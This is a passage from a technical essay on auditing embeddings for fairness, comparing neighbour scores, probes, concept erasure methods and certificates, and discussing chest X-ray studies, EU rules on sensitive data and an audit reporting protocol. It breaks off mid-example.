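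FARE then computes the certificate by counting the members of each group in each cell. Suppose the two groups are equally large, each of three cells contains a third of the people, and group 1 makes up 60%, 50% and 40% of the cells. The best classifier guesses the larger group in each cell, for a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.60)/3 = 0.567 and a maximum gap of 0.13. These shares come from a sample, so FARE replaces each one with an upper confidence limit. With 1,000 people per cell, the limits are about 0.64, 0.54 and 0.64. Adding a small margin for uncertainty about the cell sizes gives a certified maximum gap of about 0.22. With 10,000 people per cell, it would be about 0.16.

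FARE makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the kind of classifier, but it does assume that the people used for counting are independent draws from the population that will use the embedding, and that they were not used to build the tree. The certificate can also be much higher than the measured gap. For one prediction task on health records, the measured gap was at most 0.20 while the certificate was 0.73. For three of the five tasks, a stricter setting that kept the measured gap at or below 0.05 had a certificate of 0.12.

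The counting works for any embedding with few enough distinct values, but not for an ordinary neural embedding, where almost every person has a unique position. An auditor could group those positions into cells and count within them, but the resulting limit would only apply to classifiers given the cell instead of the full embedding.

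## Why neighbour scores and probes can disagree

The four-corner example in the first section showed that neighbours can share an attribute that a linear probe misses. A linear probe can also recover an attribute that neighbours don't share. With unlimited data, the neighbour score would detect any attribute that some classifier can recover, but real datasets are often too small for this.

### From the disagreement rate to the best possible classifier

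Let q be the probability that a person at a given point of the embedding belongs to a particular group. As a dataset grows, people's nearest neighbours get closer, until neighbours have nearly the same q. Two neighbours' attributes then differ with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), so the disagreement rate D tends to the average of 2q(1 − q) over everyone.

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used this limit to bound the error rate R of the best possible classifier:

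(1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 ≤ R ≤ D.

The upper bound holds because copying the nearest neighbour's attribute is a classifier with an error rate of D, and the best classifier can't do worse. For the lower bound, the best classifier's error at a point, e, is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and D is the average of 2e(1 − e). The graph of 2e(1 − e) bends downwards, so this average is at most 2R(1 − R), and solving D ≤ 2R(1 − R) for R gives the bound. Cover and Hart's proof required fairly smooth distributions, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result for all distributions.

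If D is 0.32, then R lies between (1 − √(1 − 0.64))/2 = 0.20 and 0.32, so the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. Both extremes can occur. If q is 0.2 or 0.8 everywhere, D is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the best classifier is 80% accurate. If 64% of people are in evenly mixed regions and the rest are in regions with only one group, D is also 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, but the best classifier is 68% accurate.

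These are plain accuracies. For groups of unequal size, the corrected score, c = 1 − D/C, is more useful, where C is the chance level. In a large population, D equals C minus twice the variance of q. The corrected score is therefore 0 only if q is the same everywhere, which means that the attribute is not recoverable. The balanced accuracy B of the best possible classifier satisfies

½ + c/2 ≤ B ≤ ½ + ½√(c/(2C)).

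Copying the nearest neighbour's label achieves the lower value. To get the upper value, divide the average distance of q from its mean by 2C and add ½, which gives B. That average distance can't exceed the standard deviation of q, so B can't exceed the upper value. With groups of 900 and 100 and a D of 0.16, c is 0.11 and B is between 56% and 78%.

Because of the square root, a weak leak looks even weaker in a neighbour score. Suppose the groups are equally large and q is 0.45 or 0.55 everywhere. Then D is 0.495 and the corrected score is 0.01, but the best classifier is 55% accurate. By the bound in the first section, a decision rule could accept one group 10 percentage points more often than the other.

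### Two-sample tests based on neighbours

Two-sample tests based on neighbours, like those of Zhu and Chen, date to the 1970s. *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests* (Friedman and Rafsky, 1979) proposed tests based on the minimal spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. One of these tests counts the links that join points from different samples. *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors* (Schilling, 1986) used the share of k-nearest-neighbour pairs that come from the same sample, which is 1 − D. *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test* (Henze, 1988) extended Schilling's test to other distance measures and to more than two samples.

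Schilling derived the same limit for D as Cover and Hart and showed that it holds for any fixed k. Henze and Penrose (1999) proved in *On the Multivariate Runs Test* that the share of links between samples in the spanning tree also has this limit. Both tests are therefore consistent, meaning that with enough data they will detect any difference between the distributions.

Schilling tried the test on 50 flowers from each of two iris species, using only the two measurements on which the species are most alike. With k = 10, 61.5% of neighbours belonged to the same species, 5.5 standard deviations above chance. The other 38.5% give D = 0.385, which would put the best possible accuracy between 61.5% and 74%, but these bounds are for large samples and 100 flowers are too few to rely on them.

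An auditor cannot tell from a test's consistency how much data is enough. Schilling found that with n data points, the neighbour test cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than about n^(−1/4), whereas tests designed for a particular kind of difference can often detect ones of about n^(−1/2). To find a difference one tenth as large, the neighbour test needs about 10,000 times as much data, and the specialised test needs about 100 times as much. The neighbour test needs more because a difference one tenth as large changes its score by only one hundredth as much.

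### What mixed neighbours can establish

An auditor can infer from mixed neighbours that the attribute is gone only if there are enough people for neighbours to be close and k is small enough to keep the neighbourhoods small. The distance measure must also respond to the coordinates that carry the attribute.

The first requirement is very hard to meet when an embedding has many coordinates. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (Chen, 2026) derives the distance to the nearest neighbour when the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. By this formula, with 512 coordinates and a million people, a typical person's nearest neighbour is 86% as far away as a random person. Reducing this to 50% would take about 10⁸⁶ people. Correlations between coordinates bring neighbours closer, so an auditor should check a real embedding by comparing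 the average distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance between random people.

The choice of distance measure also matters because data are limited. A person's nearest neighbours are then close only on the coordinates that contribute most to the distance, so changing the units of one coordinate can change D. It would not change the limit of D, because with unlimited data the nearest neighbours would be close on every coordinate.

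#### A strong signal in one coordinate of 512

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The first coordinate of their embeddings averages 0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The other 511 coordinates are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear rule that guesses "A" when the first coordinate is positive is wrong for about three people in ten million. A linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, would come close to this rule after training on these 2,000 people.

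A person's neighbours give almost no information about that person's group. The squared distance between two people is on average only 0.04 larger when they belong to different groups, while the noise coordinates contribute 1,022 to it on average, with a standard deviation of 64. The disagreement rate is within 0.001 of its chance level of 0.50.

Standardising the coordinates raises the 0.04 to about 3.8, still small compared with 64. With k = 10, the disagreement rate falls only to about 0.45. A permutation test would detect this drop, but its size would suggest a weak leak. Cover and Hart's formula would put the best possible accuracy at no more than 66%, when it is actually almost 100%. The formula fails because it requires neighbours to have nearly the same q, but here neighbours often come from different groups, and q is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. An auditor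 should therefore not treat the formula's result for a finite sample as an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy.

A classifier based on neighbours can be more accurate than the disagreement rate suggests, because it combines many neighbours that are each slightly informative. In the standardised embedding, a vote among each person's 100 nearest neighbours would be right about 77% of the time. The noise still lowers its accuracy, though. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, notes that adding features to a neighbour test improves its power only if they contain information about the difference between the datasets, and otherwise reduces it.

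The linear probe also depends on the coordinates' units if its training penalises large weights, as many standard versions of logistic regression do. Using a coordinate that varies by only 0.1 requires a large weight, which the penalty discourages, so the auditor should standardise the coordinates before training the probe.

#### A checkerboard

Suppose people are spread over an 8 × 8 checkerboard, with group A on the white squares and group B on the black ones. A horizontal or vertical line classifies half of them correctly, and the best diagonal line about 53%. A linear probe would therefore perform close to chance however much data it was trained on.

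With 100 people on each square and k = 10, only about one neighbour in eight is from the other group, mostly for people near the edges of squares, so the neighbour score detects the pattern that the linear probe misses. But with four people on each square, a person's ten nearest neighbours span several squares and about half are from the other group. The disagreement rate is then close to chance, although anyone who knew the pattern could still classify everyone correctly.

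#### Groups with the same centre

Some patterns show up in neither the overall disagreement rate nor a linear probe. Suppose all 512 coordinates are independent and average 0 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.2 in group B. Members of A are closer to the centre, so they are closer to nearly everyone, like the hubs described earlier. With 1,000 people in each group, almost all the nearest neighbours of both A and B members belong to A. The disagreement rate is about 0 for A and 1 for B, which averages to 0.50, the rate expected by chance.

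A linear probe also fails, because the groups have the same average position. But people in A are typically about 22.6 from the centre and people in B about 27.2, with standard deviations below 1. A cutoff between these distances classifies more than 99% of people correctly.

Chen analyses differences in spread between two samples of equal size when the number of coordinates grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The number of links within one group rises while the number within the other falls, so the total hardly changes. Chen studies a test that also uses the difference between the two counts and detects much smaller differences in spread. *A Normality Test for High-dimensional Data based on a Nearest Neighbor Approach* (2019) cites earlier work showing that tests based only on links between samples can have almost no power in high dimensions, even with sample sizes in the millions.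 These results are another reason to report neighbour scores for each group separately.

#### Neighbours from the other group

Suppose a shop's embedding includes 1,000 married couples, each a man and a woman. Spouses shop together, so their positions are almost the same and far from those of other couples. With k = 1, everyone's nearest neighbour is their spouse, so the disagreement rate is 1. Guessing the opposite of the neighbour's gender is therefore always right, as on the chessboard of women and men described earlier.

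The limit of D is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.50. This limit assumes that people are independent draws from a population, which spouses are not. A value of D well above 0.50 for two groups therefore suggests that the records are related or that the sample is too small for the limit to apply.

A probe's accuracy on the same data can depend on how the auditor splits people into training and test sets. If the auditor randomly puts half of the people in the training set, about half of the test people have a spouse there. A classifier that copies the nearest neighbour is wrong for all of these people and right for about half of the others, so its accuracy is about 25%. Reversing its guesses would give about 75%. If the auditor keeps couples together, the accuracy is about 50%, which is the right figure for a new customer whose spouse is not in the data. The auditor should state which of these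 situations the audit covers.

### Word embeddings that seemed free of gender

Researchers have found similar disagreements in word embeddings. Words that are gender-neutral in principle, such as "nurse", often have positions that reflect stereotypes. A common measure subtracts the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction, then calculates how far each word lies along it.

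Two methods had greatly reduced gender bias by this measure. Hard-debiasing removes each neutral word's component along the gender direction. GN-GloVe trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked both methods with clusters, neighbours and a trained classifier. They labelled words as male or female according to their gender association in an embedding without debiasing:

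| Check | Before hard-debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two clusters with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of gender association with neighbours' gender | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The debiasing methods changed where words sat relative to "he" and "she" but left most other distances nearly the same. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias.

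The percentages apply to words with strong gender associations. The clustering used the 500 most male and 500 most female words, and the classifier was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested on the rest. Accuracy would probably be lower for typical words.

The original measure used a single direction chosen in advance, but a trained linear probe can learn other directions, so the result is not evidence that linear probes miss gender in these embeddings. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man", and a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender association with 80.7% accuracy.

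### What remains after linear erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ten rounds reduced the linear accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ten hand-picked directions. After 35 rounds, the checks gave very different results:

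| Check | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | not reported | 85.0% |
| Accuracy of a support vector machine with curved boundaries | not reported | about chance |
| Overlap of two clusters with gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of professions' gender association with neighbours' gender | 0.852 | 0.734 |

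The linear classifier, the clusters and the support vector machine suggest gender is gone, but the neural network and the neighbours show it is still there. Gonen and Goldberg had used the same kind of support vector machine to find gender after hard-debiasing. An auditor who tries only one nonlinear classifier can therefore miss a large leak.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still have mostly male-associated neighbours because it remains close to other scientific words. Linear erasure methods are often designed to preserve such relationships. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between the groups' average positions, protected against linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less. A neighbour score may therefore change little after an erasure that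 prevents every linear probe from recovering the attribute.

#### Equal averages and hidden differences

LEACE, a later method, makes the groups' average positions equal while changing the embedding as little as possible. He and colleagues explain that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A fully trained logistic regression therefore has an AUC of 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but this doesn't show how well it would predict the attribute for new people.

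If the groups already have the same average position, as in the example with different spreads, LEACE changes nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example of two groups, each with two points, that a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE.

Equal averages can also hide differences within parts of the population. He and colleagues study chest X-rays that a hospital shares for detecting a collapsed lung, when it does not want to reveal who has a chest tube. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and that after erasure one coordinate has these values, apart from a little noise:

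| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| No tube | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Patients with and without a tube both average 0.2, so a logistic regression predicting tube status gives everyone the same score. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always have lower values. A patient's neighbours have the same diagnosis and tube status, so a neighbour score would show that the embedding reveals tube status.

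He and colleagues found such leaks in practice. In hospital X-rays, tube status was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis, even though predicting it from the embeddings worked worse than predicting it from the diagnosis alone. Similar leaks remained in embeddings of celebrity photographs from all four image models they tested.

The paper also proves that if the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, no embedding can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. Its version of LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall.

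#### Nonlinear erasure

Other methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions so that the groups' distributions become similar. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder the attribute was to recover, and in some settings probe accuracy fell almost to chance.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that existing erasure methods remained vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their own method removes the attribute gradually, which shows how much useful information is lost at each stage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise says that training against nonlinear adversaries often leaves the erasure incomplete, and that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees.

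### An attribute ordered along one axis

Bingham and colleagues, whose experiments with withheld age and income appeared in the first section, look for a pattern across the whole embedding. They define structured leakage as a correlation between an attribute and position along a single straight axis. Unlike a neighbour score, this measure doesn't require people with the same attribute value to be close together.

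The SOMtime method uses a self-organising map, a square grid of prototypes that each hold a typical set of feature values. Training moves the prototype closest to each record, and its neighbours on the grid, towards that record. Each person then gets three coordinates. Two give the grid position of the prototype closest to their record, and the third is the distance between the record and that prototype.

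The first dataset contains answers to 22 questions about ethics from the World Values Survey, with age withheld. The second contains US census records, from which they also removed features strongly correlated with the withheld attribute. The table compares the third coordinate's rank correlation with the highest one from any of the other methods, which included principal component analysis, t-SNE and autoencoders:

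| Data and withheld attribute | SOMtime | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, age | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Germany, age | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Romania, age | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| China, age | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| United States, age | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Census, age | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Census, income | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Census, capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 |

#### The bound on group differences

Bingham and colleagues also calculate how far apart two groups must be along such an axis. Let p be one group's share of the population, σ the standard deviation of the coordinate and r its correlation with group membership. The covariance between the coordinate and membership is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group averages. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, σ and √(p(1 − p)), gives r, so

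difference between group averages = |r|σ/√(p(1 − p)).

With groups of equal size and r = 0.80, the group averages on the coordinate are 1.6σ apart, so using the coordinate as a score would produce the same gap in average scores. If the coordinate were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cutoff halfway between the averages would identify the group with 91% accuracy.

The formula is exact, but it applies to an attribute with two values. To find the gap between younger and older people, an analyst cannot use the correlation with age in years. They would first have to divide people into two age groups and recalculate r.

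#### How fair the comparison is

In one respect, the comparison is stricter for SOMtime than for the other methods. Bingham and colleagues fixed SOMtime's axis in advance, but scored the other methods by both their best single coordinate and their best linear combination of coordinates, using regression with cross-validation.

The study did not use nonlinear probes on any of the embeddings. One autoencoder reduced the Canadian answers to 22 numbers from which it could reconstruct them almost perfectly, so those numbers must have kept nearly all the information about age that the answers contained. Yet the best linear combination of them had a correlation of only 0.42 with age. The gap between 0.85 and 0.44 may therefore reflect how easily a linear probe can recover age from each embedding, rather than how much information about age the embedding contains.

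The correlation may also not hold for new people. The map had about 195,000 prototypes for the 4,018 Canadians, or 48 per person, so the remaining distance may depend on details of the training as well as on people's answers. The correlation also varied from 0.62 to 0.85 with the learning rate, although Bingham and colleagues say they chose the rate without looking at age. The natural next check would be to place new people on a finished map, but they report no such test.

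Structured leakage is one kind of leakage a linear probe can find, since a linear regression on the three coordinates could use the same axis. A neighbour score might miss it. The Canadian grid is about 441 prototypes wide, so differences in grid position could easily outweigh differences in the third coordinate in a nearest-neighbour search. Bingham and colleagues rescale the coordinates to give the third more influence before tracing the order of the age groups.

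## What a fairness audit can conclude from these measures

Neighbour scores and probes can give opposite answers about the same embedding, so an auditor should first settle which question the audit has to answer. Four questions come up often:

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Will search, recommendation or clustering group people by the attribute? | Neighbour scores, or the make-up of the clusters |
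| Could someone infer the attribute? | Strong probes, tested on new people |
| Could any later classifier treat the groups unequally? | An upper limit on the best possible classifier |
| Does a particular model treat the groups unequally now? | The model's decisions |

Neighbour scores are directly relevant to search and recommendation because these systems also use neighbours. If a job site shows employers the 20 candidates most similar to one they liked, the auditor should set k to 20 and use the site's distance measure. The score then describes what employers will see, whether or not a neural network could recover ethnicity from the same embeddings. For clustering, the auditor should run the company's method and count how many people from each group are in each cluster.

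An auditor assessing inference risk should also state what access and data the attacker is assumed to have. Aalmoes and colleagues assume an attacker who can query a model and has separate records from the same population that include the sensitive attribute. Training a probe also assumes access to labelled records like these.

A probe can show that a later classifier could discriminate, but ruling this out requires an upper limit on how unfair any later classifier could be. These limits exist for embeddings designed to allow them, as in FARE. For an ordinary neural embedding, the answer to the third question is usually unknown.

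### Practical differences between neighbour scores and probes

Neighbour scores take less computation than probes when an audit covers many attributes, because every new attribute needs new probes. To compute neighbour scores for 10,000 people, the software calculates about 50 million distances once, then only recounts labels for each further attribute or shuffle.

The choices involved in a probe are easier to settle than those involved in a Laplacian score or label homogeneity. Any probe that clearly beats chance on people it wasn't trained on has recovered the attribute, so the auditor can keep the best one. There is no equally simple rule for choosing k, the distance measure or the scaling, unless a particular system fixes them.

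A neighbour score can use every labelled person, while a probe needs some people set aside for validation and testing. However, the score can detect fine patterns only if the neighbours are close together, and when labels are missing, the nearest labelled neighbours are farther away. If one person in ten has disclosed their ethnicity, someone's ten nearest labelled neighbours are spread over roughly their hundred nearest neighbours overall.

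Neighbour scores are easier to explain to people without statistical training, for example as "women make up 60% of women's neighbours and 50% of users". Each person also has their own neighbour count, so an auditor can find where a leak is concentrated, for instance among applicants from two universities. A linear probe gives a direction in the embedding along which the groups differ, which a developer can try to remove. An auditor can also compare a nonlinear probe's accuracy in different parts of the embedding.

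A developer can get a good neighbour score without removing any information. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the others are unrelated to gender. Dividing that coordinate by 1,000 would bring the disagreement rate to about chance, but anyone could multiply it by 1,000 again. Standardising the coordinates before training a probe undoes this rescaling. But a developer can still defeat linear probes by making the groups' averages equal, or a known nonlinear classifier by training the embedding against it. The auditor should therefore choose the final set of probes without telling the developer in advance.

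### What chest X-ray models encode and what they use

The debate about whether a recoverable attribute matters has centred on chest X-rays. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that the internal features of disease-detection models could predict race, and warned that the models might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues replied that predicting race from the features cannot show that the models use it.

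Their argument uses points that have a colour, a shape and two coordinates. Colour depends on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, shape depends on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the two are unrelated. A model that classifies colour needs both coordinates, so a probe on those coordinates can recover shape perfectly, but shape can't be inferred from the model's decisions about colour. If colour and shape were strongly correlated, the probe would do equally well, and shape could also be inferred from those decisions.

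Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity. The sensitivity claim is reasonable for the models they studied, whose last step is a linear rule. If no linear rule could separate the groups, that step could not give them different rates of positive decisions. The failure of one poorly trained probe would not show that no such rule exists.

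To test the argument, they trained a standard image network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race. They did the same with a network trained only on White patients, one trained on everyday photographs and one with random weights. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the preprint of the study, report these AUCs for distinguishing each group from the other two:

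| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had been trained on no X-rays, yet a probe could recover race from its features about as well as from the disease model's. The probe result is therefore no evidence that learning to detect disease caused the disease model to encode race. But for an auditor concerned with whether race can be inferred from the features, all four networks leak it, including the untrained one.

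Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. On the CheXpert dataset, its AUC for "no finding", the label for a scan without disease, was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network. The extra labels did not help, which suggests that sex and race were of little use for detecting disease, but it could also mean that the disease-only network already used them. As evidence against the second explanation, the joint network predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe on the disease-only network, and sex about 0.07 higher. In the joint network, the features that best separated disease also lay in a different direction from those that best separated sex and race.

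Glocker and colleagues found that resampling the test set to balance race, age and disease rates removed one racial gap in the disease model's errors but not another. Before resampling, the model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with disease as "no finding", compared with 20% of White and Asian patients. After resampling, the figure was 20% for every group, but the model still detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients and 80% of Asian patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that their plots might not show weak links, and some of their statistical tests showed associations between race and the model's outputs.

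### Later tests of use

An audit can connect encoding with use by checking whether the two vary together. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair their predictions are. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compares the features of a general-purpose X-ray model across sex and race, then looks for matching differences in its accuracy.

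Some researchers give encoding a larger role in unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* repeated the frozen-network test with X-ray, eye and skin images, found information about age, race and sex across the tasks, and concluded that encoding it leads to fairness gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays and described the model's demographic encoding as "beyond human levels". If that is right, a hospital cannot rely on doctors to notice what the model encodes by looking at the images.

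Kim and colleagues object that the earlier chest X-ray work by Glocker and colleagues measured encoding without testing whether it drove the diagnoses. Their 2026 study used 230,697 images from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 attributes, they removed the attribute's linear signal from the embedding, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how far its AUC fell. They did this for six models:

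| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The best predictor of the size of the fall was how strongly the attribute and the finding were associated among the patients, which explained 51% of the variation. How well the embedding encoded the attribute added less than one percentage point. This makes sense because signs of heart failure help a classifier detect fluid in the lungs, whereas a patient's sex helps little.

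Removing an attribute also did little to make accuracy more equal. Across four racial groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest AUC was 0.071 before Kim and colleagues removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and an associated heart condition widened the gap to 0.079. Part of this gap is probably noise, because it is measured between the two most extreme groups and some groups were small. Averaged over all the tests, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

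A model can make unequal decisions even if removing the sensitive attribute barely lowers its AUC. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients score 1.5 higher on average. If both sexes are equally likely to be sick and the model adds 0.1 to every woman's score and subtracts 0.1 from every man's, the AUC changes by only about 0.001. But with a cutoff that wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients overall, the model flags about 23% of healthy women and 17% of healthy men. To test whether a model uses the attribute, an auditor should compare error rates at the actual cutoff before and after removing it. At a fixed cutoff, Kim and colleagues found gaps in false positive rates of 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race, compared with AUC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07.

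The method also covers only linear use of frozen embeddings. A nonlinear classifier, or a model retrained for a new task, might use the information about sex and race that remains after removal.

### Whether recoverability is itself a harm

The chest X-ray studies suggest that a hospital with one diagnostic model should worry more about the model's errors than about whether a probe can recover the sensitive attribute. Removing the attribute may not make those errors more equal across groups. Glocker and colleagues add that some fairness methods may even need information about group membership.

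A hospital that publishes its embeddings cannot inspect a model that an insurer will build from them in five years. Under the bound from the first section, that model could make unequal decisions if the sensitive attribute is recoverable. Bingham and colleagues argue that any later use of an embedding organised along a sensitive axis "inherits a fairness risk before any supervised task is defined", and they regard an audit for this kind of leakage as a fairness audit.

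They prove only that some later use will treat the groups differently, not that every use will. Cutting the axis into segments can also fail to separate the groups at all, although they state that it always separates them to some extent. Whether the leak leads to unequal treatment depends on where the user cuts. Suppose half of each group is at 0 on the axis, and the other half is at 1 in one group and at 3 in the other. The averages differ, so the axis is correlated with group membership. A cut at 0.5 puts half of each group on either side, while a cut at 2 puts half of one group and none of the other on the far side.

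Inferring a sensitive attribute can also harm people when it leads to no unequal decision. Someone whose employer infers a pregnancy or an illness from an embedding has lost privacy even if the employer never acts on it. Aalmoes and colleagues treat successful inference as a privacy risk in itself. The disagreement is partly about which harms an audit should cover and partly about control over how the embedding is used. An organisation that keeps an embedding to itself can audit each use as it arises, but one that gives the embedding to others has to consider uses it will never see.

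### Auditing decisions without recovering the attribute

Ajarra and Basu (2026) use "probe" in a different sense in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their bias probes compare a finished model's decisions between groups, rather than predicting anyone's attribute from an embedding. The auditor already knows which group each person belongs to and selects whose data to submit to the model.

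The main result is the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. If a lender approves 62%, 55% and 48% of applicants in three groups, this difference is 14 percentage points. The method also records which group the model favours and identifies the kinds of people for whom the gap is large. The auditor does not have to rebuild the model, and so avoids a step that could allow someone to copy it.

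Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who alters answers to hide a gap. A more robust version of their method still works if the owner alters each comparison with probability below one half. A company could similarly submit a cleaned embedding for audit and use another in practice, so the auditor should compute the embedding with the company's deployed software.

If the embedding is a model's only input, a gap between groups in its decisions also shows that the attribute is recoverable. A gap of 14 points means that the best possible classifier of the attribute has a balanced accuracy of at least 57%. But a model can treat the groups equally even when its embedding reveals ethnicity almost perfectly. An audit of decisions therefore covers one model at one time, and the next model built on the same embedding needs its own audit.

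### Access to sensitive labels

An auditor needs to know the sensitive attribute of at least some people to compute a neighbour score, train a probe or compare decisions. SOMtime, which Bingham and colleagues present as a method that needs no labels, can draw its map without them, but an auditor still has to know people's ages to discover that an axis of the map follows age.

Collecting these labels can be legally difficult in the European Union, where the data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover race and ethnicity, political views, religion and philosophical convictions, union membership, health, genetic information, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender and age are not on the list, so the ordinary data protection rules apply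 to them.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which originally made an exception for bias detection only in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains that a bank deciding on mortgages could rely on this exception, but a dating app could not.

A broader exception is now in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 July 2026. Under the new Article 4a, as printed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

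- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security and privacy measures protect them, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
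- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data were not enough.

Article 4a also allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, to process such data under the same conditions. The suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The dating app might therefore now qualify. This part of the article permits bias detection but does not require it.

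The ban on access by other parties may prevent a company from sending ethnicity labels to an outside auditor, so the company might have to run the auditor's code itself and return only totals. Because of the deletion rule, a later audit may need new labels. The company should probably delete the trained probe as well, since anyone who had it could use it to guess the ethnicity of new people.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring credit applications and marking exams among high-risk uses. It also lists a ban on sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. A company planning to train an ethnicity probe on face embeddings should take legal advice on whether the ban applies.

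### A reporting protocol

An audit report can be short if it covers the following:

1. The question, the intended uses of the embedding and the software version.
2. The source of the labels, the number of people in each group, the share without labels and the legal basis.
3. The neighbour score with its k, distance measure, scaling and chance level, the corrected score for several values of k, and the results for each group.
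4. The kinds of probe tried, the best one's balanced accuracy on new people with a confidence interval, and its accuracy with fewer training labels.
5. An upper limit for all classifiers, or a statement that there is none.
6. The decisions of any existing model, compared between groups with a confidence interval.
7. A separate conclusion for each question.

Suppose a recruitment firm turns CVs into embeddings of 256 numbers. Its website shows employers the 20 candidates most similar to one they select, and its own model shortlists applicants. The firm also plans to share the embeddings with partner firms. Of its 25,000 applicants, 10,000 have disclosed their ethnicity, with 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B.

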